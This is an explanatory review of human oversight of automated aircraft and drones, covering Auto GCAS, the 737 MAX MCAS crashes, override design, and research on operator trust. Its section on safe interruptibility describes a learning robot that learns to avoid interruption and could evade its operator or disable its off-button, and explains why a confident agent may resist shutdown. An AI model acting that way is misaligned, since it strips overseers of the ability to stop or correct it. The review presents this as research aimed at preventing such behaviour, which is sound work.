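The system that rescued the student in 2016 is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It is a form of run-time assurance in which a human pilot is the primary controller, and it contains no machine learning. Lockheed Martin, one of its developers, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

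Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path, plus a buffer, is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. A pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start one by hand, turn the system off, or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

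The collision avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, with collision prevention last, was critical to the system's acceptance. Much of the design specifies when the system should not act. It stays inactive during landing and refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the avoidance manoeuvre, and when a part it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

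To decide how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each recovery by the time still available, with zero meaning that the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If less time than that remained, an alert pilot would already have acted, so an automatic recovery didn't count as a nuisance.

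Accounts of how many lives the system has saved differ slightly, which may only reflect when each was written. Lockheed Martin gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, as do Hobbs and Li, while the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These counts come from the system's developers and sponsors, and nobody can rerun a flight without the system, but a pilot unconscious in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. As of May 2026, the service was still expanding and upgrading the system on its F-16s, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

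Psychologists studied how pilots came to accept the system. Pilots liked the manoeuvre because it matched their training, and they trusted the system more because they could turn it off. Test pilots also trusted it more once they knew that it was 98% reliable. False alarms were the main threat to that trust. One pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Several later papers repeat this prediction, but it is one person's opinion. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, cited it alongside research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to deactivate critical alarm systems.

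Auto GCAS is often the first example given for machine priority, but it supports only part of the case because the pilot keeps the final say. It acts without the pilot's input, and for a second or two it overrides whatever the pilot is doing with the controls. A conscious pilot who objects can still cancel it, so the system takes over only when the pilot is unaware or does not object.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

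The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that also moved the aircraft without the pilots' approval. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the angle between the wing and the airflow was already large. MCAS was designed to make the controls feel as regulators required, not to serve as an emergency system. When the angle grew too large in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

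The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that this sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high when Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta in October 2018. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which tilt the stabiliser electrically, but MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still read high. It did so more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

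The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. The crew that day turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and flew safely to their destination. The pilots of flight 610 had the same effective override, but they had to find it amid several conflicting warnings, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had also removed a more instinctive override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but on the MAX this did not stop MCAS.

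Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots as the backup. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In one of Boeing's simulator tests, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

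Knowing about the cutout switches wasn't always enough either. In March 2019, after Boeing had told airlines about the procedure, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They appear to have restored the motor's power, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died. In its final report, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) blamed MCAS's repeated commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that they were a cause, but objected that the investigators had given too little weight to the crew's handling of thrust and trim.

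MCAS fails most of the tests in the argument for machine priority. It relied on one sensor without checking it against the other. Its response was tolerable once, but repeated activations added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up. No emergency required it to act faster than they could. The changes that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in 2020 address these faults. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

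### Why an override has to hold

The crew of flight 610 overrode MCAS more than 20 times, and each override worked for a few seconds. An effective override must begin before the harm occurs and last until the danger has passed or the person hands control back.

Software can undo an override even when its sensors are working properly. Suppose the supervisor steers a drone away from a balcony by hand. If its mission software still lists "photograph the crack" as unfinished, the drone may fly straight back when she lets go of the sticks. Some controllers also work against the correction while she is making it. Many add up past errors, so that a drone blown slightly off course pushes harder until it is back on its route. If she holds the drone away from its route, the software counts the whole displacement as an error, and the accumulated push can throw the drone towards the wall when she releases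 it. Engineers call this integral windup, and they prevent it by freezing or resetting the sum when someone else takes control. An override should similarly cancel or suspend the unfinished task as well as the motion.

Systems that learn from experience add another difficulty, because an interruption can change what they learn. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong first stated this problem formally for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it learns to prefer staying indoors, even though its owners want it to go out in dry weather. A more capable robot might learn to avoid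 the person or disable the button.

Their definition of a safely interruptible agent is one that still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it. Whether an agent meets the definition can depend on a small detail of its learning rule. Two classic rules estimate the value of an action as follows:

Sarsa: reward now + discount × value of the action actually taken next

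Q-learning: reward now + discount × value of the best action available next

If a person forces the next action and the result is poor, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the earlier action, and the agent learns to avoid situations in which people intervene. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action the agent could have taken, so the forced action doesn't lower it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, that Sarsa isn't, and that a simple change to Sarsa fixes it. Their proof is awkward to apply to an emergency stop because it requires interruptions to fail sometimes, though more and more rarely, so that the agent can keep exploring.

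*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to several agents that learn side by side, where interrupting one also alters what the others learn. Its solution was to leave the interrupted steps out of the training data. Another extension, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), examined the agent's motives. A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision gives it information about what she wants. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain or rates her judgement lower. This is the same argument for giving the machine priority, except that the robot, rather than its designer, judges how reliable the person is.

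These results matter less for a drone whose developers freeze its software after training. They become relevant when developers retrain the software on records of real flights, because those records include the overrides. Safety filters raise the same issue, since each correction is an interruption. Engineers sometimes run a filter during training to protect the hardware, and Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to do this as an open research question.

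### People flying with a filtered AI pilot

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested how a safety filter affects the people who depend on it. Their participants, who were not professional pilots, sat in a simulated aircraft cabin at the Georgia Institute of Technology and identified ships off a coast while software flew the aircraft. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons. In one condition, the software followed a fixed search pattern, and participants had to set new waypoints to avoid these danger zones. In the other, participants could still set waypoints, but a filter kept the aircraft out of the danger zones by routing it around them.

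With few ships, there was hardly any damage in either condition. With twice as many ships moving three times as fast, damage rose when participants had to steer and stayed low with the filter. Missions took longer with the filter, but results varied much less from person to person. On a combined score for damage and time that ran from 0 to 1, the scores of the middle half of participants spanned 0.163 without the filter and 0.057 with it.

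Participants seem to have been less aware of the situation when they used the filter. After each busy session they answered a question about it, and 70.3% passed without the filter, compared with 44.4% with it. This evidence is fairly weak, because each score rests on a single question and the questions differed. For example, one was about how many red targets had appeared, and another was about which quarter of the area was emptiest. Eye-tracking data showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much in both conditions, so any loss of awareness didn't come from looking away.

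Sometimes danger zones overlapped or closed in on the aircraft, and no command could satisfy every safety condition at once. The filter's optimisation then had no solution, and the software flew on into the zone without warning. Participants who didn't notice and steer away took damage. Auto GCAS has a rule for its own failures, but this filter had no backup, so safety depended on participants noticing the danger even though the filter had relieved them of watching for it.

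*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, covers 27 participants and two further versions of the software. In one version, participants could only request a waypoint, and the software sometimes rejected the request without explanation. Participants found this version the most frustrating of the four. In the other, they could ask for a better search pattern and then accept or reject the software's suggestion. In the busy sessions, participants had the best awareness with this version, perhaps because they had to think about each suggestion before accepting it.

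Participants generally liked the collision avoidance, and several said it gave them peace of mind. Those who had seen it fail said they trusted it less afterwards. Most participants were willing to let the software handle general navigation but reluctant to trust it with precise flying close to enemy ships.

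## What trust in a machine is, and how experience changes it

The people who flew with the filtered AI pilot trusted it more for some jobs than for others, and trusted it less after they saw it fail. To predict whether a supervisor will override a drone, a researcher needs to know what the supervisor trusts it to do, how much, and how recent events have changed that trust.

### Trust and reliance

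The most common definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research into trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. The supervisor in the van is in no physical danger, but she answers for the safety of the residents behind the balconies, so she has something to lose. If nothing could go wrong, or if she could predict exactly what each drone would do, she wouldn't need to trust them.

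Earlier researchers had used "trust" to mean several different things, including an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, and the act of taking it. Lee and See separate these with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of leaving a decision to the machine, whatever the person feels about it.

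Trust and reliance usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose the supervisor distrusts the third drone, which has twice drifted towards a wall, but she is busy rescuing the second. She leaves the third to carry on alone, relying on it without trusting it, and a record of her overrides would look the same as if she trusted it completely. Now suppose she trusts all four drones, but her employer requires her to check and approve every approach to a wall. A record of those checks would make her look wary. She might also take over a drone she trusts because she wants to practise, or leave one alone because switching to manual control takes longer than the task.

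Researchers can't measure trust just by counting overrides. Questionnaires are also imperfect, because people usually fill them in after a session, when their trust may have changed. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to record both attitude and behaviour as they happened. Its 28 participants used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, switching without notice every three minutes between good paths and poor ones that could lead a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could inspect a path before deciding, accept one without looking, or reject them all. They could also update a rating of their trust at any time. Behaviour that suggests high trust was more common when participants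 reported high trust, so the rating captured something that affects reliance.

### Trustworthiness and self-confidence

Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is how well the machine can do the job. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness in the current situation. Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse. A supervisor might trust a drone that completes 70% of its approaches about as much as one that completes 99%. She might also hold one opinion of the whole aircraft, even though it follows walls well and detects glass badly, or fail to revise her opinion when the wind picks up.

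Some later work blurs these distinctions. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, for example, describes calibrated trust as reliance that suits the system's capability and the context. By that definition, the supervisor whose employer makes her approve every step would have badly calibrated trust, even if her opinion of the drones were accurate.

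Whether a person takes over also depends on how well she thinks she would do the job. Lee and See report that operators tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in their own skill and low trust in the machine, and the automatic controller when the reverse was true. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it and reliance on it more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. So if two supervisors trust a drone equally, the one more confident in her own flying may take over first.

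Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the researchers built the automation from each participant's own earlier behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as the participant did. Participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

### What people base their trust on

Lee and See describe three kinds of grounds for trusting a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built and whether the person is using it as its designers intended.

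If an inspection drone has flown past 200 brick walls without touching one, its performance gives the supervisor good reason to trust it near the next brick wall, but little reason to trust it near a glass front. To see that the record doesn't apply there, she needs to know something about the drone's process, namely that its range sensors often miss glass. If someone asks her to use the drone to lower a lifebuoy to a swimmer, its purpose should make her hesitate, because nobody designed it to carry a swinging load. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had no information about the performance, process or purpose of MCAS.

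Trust between people often begins with a record of performance and deepens into faith. Trust in a machine can develop in the opposite order, because a new user has read what the machine is for but hasn't yet seen it work. In one study that Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of an automatic controller's purpose began with a high level of faith in it, and judged its dependability and predictability later. Trust that rests on a single basis also tends to be fragile. For example, a supervisor who knows only that a drone has never failed has no way to make sense of its first failure.

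Trust is also commonly divided by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on circumstances such as the weather or their workload, and learned trust comes from experience with the system or others like it. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* traces a version of this division to the researchers Marsh and Dibben.

People who are inclined to trust machines are not necessarily gullible. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency, then had them monitor a machine of constant reliability. Those who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but leave this for others to test.

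Learned trust doesn't always grow with experience either. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had never used an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. After seeing its mistakes, they trusted it less, even when it outperformed them. They stopped neglecting the aid when the researchers gave them continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own. A supervisor who sees each error her drone makes, but has no tally of her own, could easily underrate it in the same way.

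### A worked model of gaining and losing trust

Most early studies measured trust once, usually at the end of an experiment. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) calls this a "snapshot" view that ignores how trust can strengthen or decay from one interaction to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two people may have the same level of trust at one moment and still differ in how their trust changes.

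A simple model shows how trust might move. (All its figures are illustrative.) Let trust run from 0 to 1. Each success closes 5% of the gap between the supervisor's current trust and full trust, and each failure removes 30% of the trust she has:

after a success: new trust = trust + 0.05 × (1 − trust)

after a failure: new trust = 0.7 × trust

Suppose her trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.82 as she watches the drone complete 20 approaches. The drone then brushes a wall, and her trust drops to 0.57, losing most of that gain. She needs about 17 more successes to return to 0.82. The same failure at the start would have lowered her trust only from 0.5 to 0.35, and six successes would have restored it.

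If the drone succeeds with a fixed probability p, her trust eventually fluctuates around the level at which average gains equal average losses:

long-run average trust = 0.05p / (0.05p + 0.3(1 − p))

| Share of approaches that succeed | Long-run average trust |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.94 |

Trust and reliability are on different scales, so a trust value of 0.76 for a drone that succeeds 95% of the time doesn't mean she trusts it too little. The table shows how much rare failures affect her trust. Raising the drone's success rate from 95% to 99% removes only four failures in every hundred approaches, but it increases her average trust by almost a quarter.

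### How well the simple model matches the evidence

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* lists three regularities in how people's trust changes. Current trust depends on trust a moment earlier, failures change trust more than successes do, and an average person's trust settles with repeated use of the same machine. The worked model includes the first two but represents the third poorly, because the thousandth failure still removes 30% of her trust, just as the first did.

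A model in the same line of research deals with this by treating trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two running totals. Successes add to one total and failures to the other, and average trust is the success total divided by the sum of both. Suppose, again for illustration, that both totals start at 1, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 6. A failure then lowers average trust from 0.95 to 0.75 if it follows 20 successes, but only from 0.995 to 0.97 if it follows 200.

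Neither model distinguishes between kinds of failure. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant one. If a drone always flies a metre too close to the wall, its supervisor can set the route a metre further out and go on using it, but she can't correct for a drone that strays 30 centimetres in a different direction each time. First impressions also last, so people who started with an unreliable machine that later improved still trusted it less than its improved record deserved.

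The extra weight of failures isn't fixed either. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) found that it depended on how often failures occurred and whether the team had ways to repair trust. In the same simulation, the scenario with the lowest trust had the highest productivity, and the one with the worst performance had the highest trust. Simulated people follow their programmers' rules, so this shows that trust and performance can diverge but is weak evidence of how often they do.

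The most important omission is that trust affects what the supervisor can observe. Suppose she watched those first 20 approaches during training, and from then on flies by hand whenever her trust is below 0.6. After the failure, her trust is 0.57, so she takes over. The drone then makes no more approaches of its own for her to see, so her trust stays at 0.57. In an early experiment, trust didn't fully recover after the machine's reliability improved, and Lee and See suggest that one reason may be the difficulty of observing automation that isn't in use. This difficulty is greatest with automation that carries out actions. A supervisor can compare the image software's crack markings with the pictures even if she never acts on the markings, but she can't watch a drone fly itself while she is flying it.

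This loop can also turn a small difference in initial trust into a large one. A supervisor who starts with just enough trust to use the drone keeps using it and comes to trust it more, while a colleague who starts with slightly too little never finds out how good it is. Some studies have found that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain point, but their estimates of that point range from 60% to 90%, so it probably depends on the system and the task.

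### Fitting a model to 51 people

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a model of this general kind to people's reports of their own trust. Participants supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched an area 50 kilometres by 50 kilometres for 30 survivors. They set the ring's width with a slider. A wider ring covered ground faster but was less likely to confirm a survivor. Participants also solved subtraction problems for points. Whenever their trust changed, they reported a rise or fall, and each report counted as a change of five percentage points. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report.

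The central equation is:

trust at the next step = A × trust now + B × performance + G

A sets how much trust carries over, B sets how strongly performance changes it, and G is a constant term. An ordinary linear model uses one set of values throughout, so good and bad performance of equal size have equal and opposite effects. Williams and colleagues used a switched linear model, which has one set of values when performance is below zero and another when it is zero or above. Four more equations apply when trust is above 99.9% or below 0.1%, and keep it between 0 and 100%.

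They calculated performance as the rate at which the robots had recently found survivors, minus half their average rate since the start. A swarm that found survivors at a steady pace therefore counted as performing well, and only a marked slowdown counted as poor performance. The experiment included no events like collisions.

When they fitted one model to everybody, B was 13.6 for poor performance and 11.1 for good performance. A slowdown therefore changed trust about a fifth more than an equally large improvement did, a much smaller imbalance than in the worked example. They then sorted people into three groups by each person's value of A.

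| Group | Share of people | A: poor, good performance | B: poor, good performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998, 0.997 | 24.2, 8.88 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988, 0.997 | −2.72, −4.78 |
| Optimistic | about 8% | 0.996, 0.971 | 202, 114 |

Williams and colleagues describe the pessimists as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and the optimists as the reverse. These labels come from A alone, and the values of B don't support them. The pessimists' negative B values would mean that, other things being equal, poor performance raised their trust and good performance lowered it. These people were more likely responding to something that the performance measure missed. The optimists reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. The majority group gives the clearest evidence for unequal responses, since its B was almost three times as large for poor performance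 as for good.

The shares also fit a total of 49 people (29, 16 and 4) rather than 51, so the optimistic group probably had only four members.

To test the models, Williams and colleagues fitted them to each person's first session and predicted trust in the second. The whole-population model had a larger worst-case error than the individual models, while the pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller ones. The researchers attribute the group models' smaller errors to the individual models having fitted quirks of the first session. But the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 51, so group size may explain part of the difference.

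If group models work, a control station could estimate a new supervisor's trust after a few questions, without repeatedly interrupting her. The published tests examined whether the models predict trust, but not whether they predict when people will step in. Participants also had little at stake beyond their score. Lee and See's definition of trust requires some vulnerability, so participants' reports may have measured their opinion of the search more than their trust in the robots.

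### How much trust a situation demands

A supervisor's trust has to be high enough for what the drone is about to do. In the simple model in *Trust Us*, a person weighs trust against perceived risk and forms an intention to rely on the machine or not. The trust required can also be described as a threshold that changes with the situation. People intervene when their trust is below the threshold, either because their trust has fallen or because the threshold has risen.

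In the worked example, suppose the supervisor requires trust of 0.4 to let a drone follow its route six metres from the wall, and 0.7 to let it approach a balcony. Before the failure her trust is 0.82, so she allows both. Afterwards it is 0.57, so she leaves the drone on its route but takes over near balconies. Seven more successes on the route will bring her back above 0.7 if they restore her general trust, but they won't affect what she allows near balconies if she judges the two tasks separately.

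In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) applied the threshold idea to a real aircraft. Between 2021 and 2023, the Canadian company Ribbit collected about 200 hours of data from a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. On some flights a safety pilot on board could disengage the software with a switch, and on others a pilot supervised from the ground.

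Nobody recorded the crew's trust during these flights. Two test pilots and three engineers reconstructed it afterwards. They watched cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour, then drew curves for trust and the threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. The curves illustrate the idea but can't confirm it, because they are five people's interpretations of old recordings.

The threshold was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft moved slowly. It rose steadily during take-off as speed, vibration and workload increased. The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and any sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off reduced trust, even when it was safe. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. In cruise, the software held the flight path more precisely than the pilots did and gave a smoother ride, and the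 crew's trust slowly grew. The threshold was highest at landing, when the aircraft had to lose energy close to the ground with little room for correction.

Two episodes don't fit the idea that trust is simply a judgement of competence. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they would have, although the engineers thought it was performing as it should. Wang and colleagues represent this as impatience raising the pilot's threshold. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

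The taxiing example shows a weakness in the method, because if impatience counts as a higher threshold, almost any takeover will fit the model, whatever caused it. The five reviewers also used the number and timing of takeovers to judge how much they had trusted the software, so the recordings can't independently show that low trust caused the takeovers. Most of the paper's authors work for Ribbit, which makes the software. A stronger test would record trust and threshold before each manoeuvre and check whether they predict who takes over.

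### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to the others

A supervisor with four drones also has to decide whether one drone's failure is a reason to trust the other three less. Lee and See found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. In 2009, however, Keller and Rice found that errors by unreliable parts of a system also lowered people's trust in the reliable parts. Researchers call this the contagion or pull-down effect.

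Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* describes an experiment testing whether the contagion effect influences experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot sat in a cockpit simulator and supervised four drones through six missions. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, they heard about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack a valuable ground target. The researchers used this choice to measure reliance, and the pilots also rated their trust. The drones were all of one type in some missions and of two types, with different names, in others.

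Mator and Piper planned their drone study for 16 fighter pilots, and 13 took part (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust in human-machine teams*). Joseph Lyons and colleagues published the results as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* They found no significant loss of trust in the reliable drones when another drone misbehaved, but the unreliable drone increased the pilots' mental workload. Mixing two types of drone made no detectable difference, perhaps because the missions gave pilots little reason to care which type they were using.

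An experiment with 13 people can easily miss a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat it. The error was also mild. A drone that lags and then catches up gives a pilot less reason to doubt the other drones than one that flies into a building.

Distrust of one machine should sometimes spread to others. If the second inspection drone hits a wall because of a bent propeller, the supervisor has no reason to doubt the other three. But if it flies at a glass front because its obstacle software mistakes glass for open air, and all four drones run the same software, she should keep them all away from glass, however good their records are. She can tell these cases apart only by finding out why the drone failed.

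## Does trust rise as autonomy grows?

If people learn to trust a drone by watching it succeed, it may seem to follow that their trust will rise as drones become more autonomous. This is a common claim, but it can mean three different things:

- People trust a more autonomous design more than a less autonomous one.
- People come to trust a particular system more as it keeps working.
- People and organisations give a system more autonomy once they trust it.

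Suppose the supervisor's employer switches her four inspection drones from consent to veto overnight. They fly as well as before, but they now approach walls unless she objects, rather than only when she approves. If greater autonomy itself makes people trust a machine more, her trust will be higher the next morning. If trust comes from experience, it will change only after she has watched the drones work for a while. And if people give autonomy to machines they already trust, then somebody's trust in the drones led to the switch, rather than the other way around. Any one of these could be true without the others.

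### Comparing one design with another

In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues compared three levels of autonomy. Twenty people who had never controlled a robot swarm searched a simulated area 200 metres square for 100 hidden targets. They had 32 robots, which moved together like a flock of birds. In the manual condition, the participant set the flock's direction by dragging a line across the screen. In the fully autonomous condition, search software chose the direction and the participant could only watch. In the shared condition, the participant could switch at any time between steering the flock and letting the software steer. Every 30 seconds, participants rated their trust on a slider from −10 (strong distrust) to +10 (strong trust).

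| | Manual | Shared | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Average number of targets found | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |

Trust fell as autonomy rose. But the search software also found fewer targets than the participants did, so they may have trusted it less because it did a worse job. Nam and colleagues think participants disliked losing control, and the shared condition gives this some support. In that condition, trust averaged 4.1 while the participant was steering and 3.7 while the software was, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Trust in the same software averaged only 2.6 among participants who couldn't interrupt it.

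That comparison is also confounded, because participants in the shared condition saw less of the software's worst performance. A warning appeared whenever the robots had found three or fewer targets in the last 15 seconds, and if the poor results continued, the system recommended switching to the other way of steering.

Participants' trust barely followed the rate at which the robots were finding targets. The correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.14 under full autonomy and close to zero in the other conditions. If participants had judged the robots purely by results, their trust should also have followed this rate, so poor results are a less convincing explanation for the low trust. They can't be ruled out, though, because the screen displayed the number of targets found and participants could compare whole sessions.

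It is also unclear what the ratings measured. Nam and colleagues asked participants to consider the robots and the control system as a whole. In the manual condition, trusting that system mostly means expecting the robots to go where they are sent, while under full autonomy it means expecting the software to choose well. A person can reasonably trust a machine that follows commands more than one that makes its own choices. High ratings in the manual condition may also partly reflect participants' confidence in their own steering.

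A better test would keep the machine's competence constant and change only who makes the decision. Rebensky and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with four simulated drones, where only the job of labelling objects moved from the participant to the software. In the manual condition, participants chose every label. Under advice, the software suggested a label, and under consent, it filled one in for the participant to confirm or change. Under veto, the software chose the label and participants could correct it afterwards. The drones were about 92% reliable at spotting objects and, when they did the labelling, at labelling them. Participants knew to expect roughly one error in ten.

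After each five-minute mission, participants rated their trust in the drones. The ratings did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The analysis covered 41 people, which may be too few to detect a small difference. Rebensky and colleagues had also removed six others whose scores for trust or distrust were unusually high or low. If those six reacted most strongly to the change in autonomy, leaving them out would have hidden part of the effect. But people with well-calibrated trust would also have given equal ratings, because the software's labels were as accurate under veto as under advice.

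Their performance did change:

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route for a convoy | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets under consent and veto than in the other two conditions, with less stress and a lighter workload. There were too few wrong routes to rank the conditions by them. But as the software took over more of the labelling, participants left more of its wrong labels uncorrected, and the most under veto. Under veto, they also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. So people can check a machine less without reporting that they trust it more, and an employer who relied on a trust questionnaire would not have noticed the change.

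Rebensky and colleagues also counted how often participants took their own photographs, as a sign that they doubted the drones. Participants did this most in the advice condition. This result is hard to interpret because taking photographs also requires spare time, and participants in the manual condition had less of it. The combined test of trust ratings and photographs was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

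Some participants disliked the veto condition even though it made their work easier. One wrote, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me." Others liked the slower pace. Rebensky and colleagues also asked participants to rate how effective each arrangement had been. Consent had the highest average rating, 4.1 out of 5, followed by manual and veto at 3.7 each and advice at 3.3.

In an older experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), people supervised several simulated drones. Nam and colleagues report that participants trusted the drones more under consent than under veto. According to Rebensky and colleagues, performance was also best under consent. A likely reason is that consent saves the operator work but keeps her involved in each decision, whereas under veto she can stop paying attention until it is too late to help.

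People sometimes trust a partly automated design more than a less automated one, however. Nam and colleagues describe a simulated military task in which Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave people different kinds of help with choosing targets to engage. Participants trusted software that ranked all their options more than a less automated version that listed them in no particular order, and more than a more automated version that showed only a few. The ranked list did useful work while still letting people see all the options.

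The pattern probably also varies with the person and the job. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, compared how much young adults, military personnel and older adults trusted automation in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The automation either supplied information or made decisions, and its reliability was either high or low. Trust depended on the combination of user group, domain, type of automation and reliability, so a finding about students supervising simulated drones may not hold for soldiers or for older adults using a medical device.

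### Watching one system over time

The argument for the claim about experience is stronger. A good system rarely fails, so most of its supervisors see only successes. If successes build trust, most supervisors will come to trust the system more.

Probability shows how strong this effect could be. If a drone fails on a fraction f of its flights, and failures are independent, the chance that a supervisor sees no failure in n flights is:

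chance of a clean record = (1 − f)ⁿ

The table gives the share of supervisors who would have a clean record, using illustrative failure rates.

| Failure rate | After 20 flights | After 100 flights | After 500 flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 13% | Almost none |
| 1 in 500 | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

If a drone fails once in 500 flights on average, 82% of its supervisors will see no failure in their first 100 flights, compared with 13% if it fails once in 50. Supervisors of the more reliable drone will therefore tend, rightly, to trust it more.

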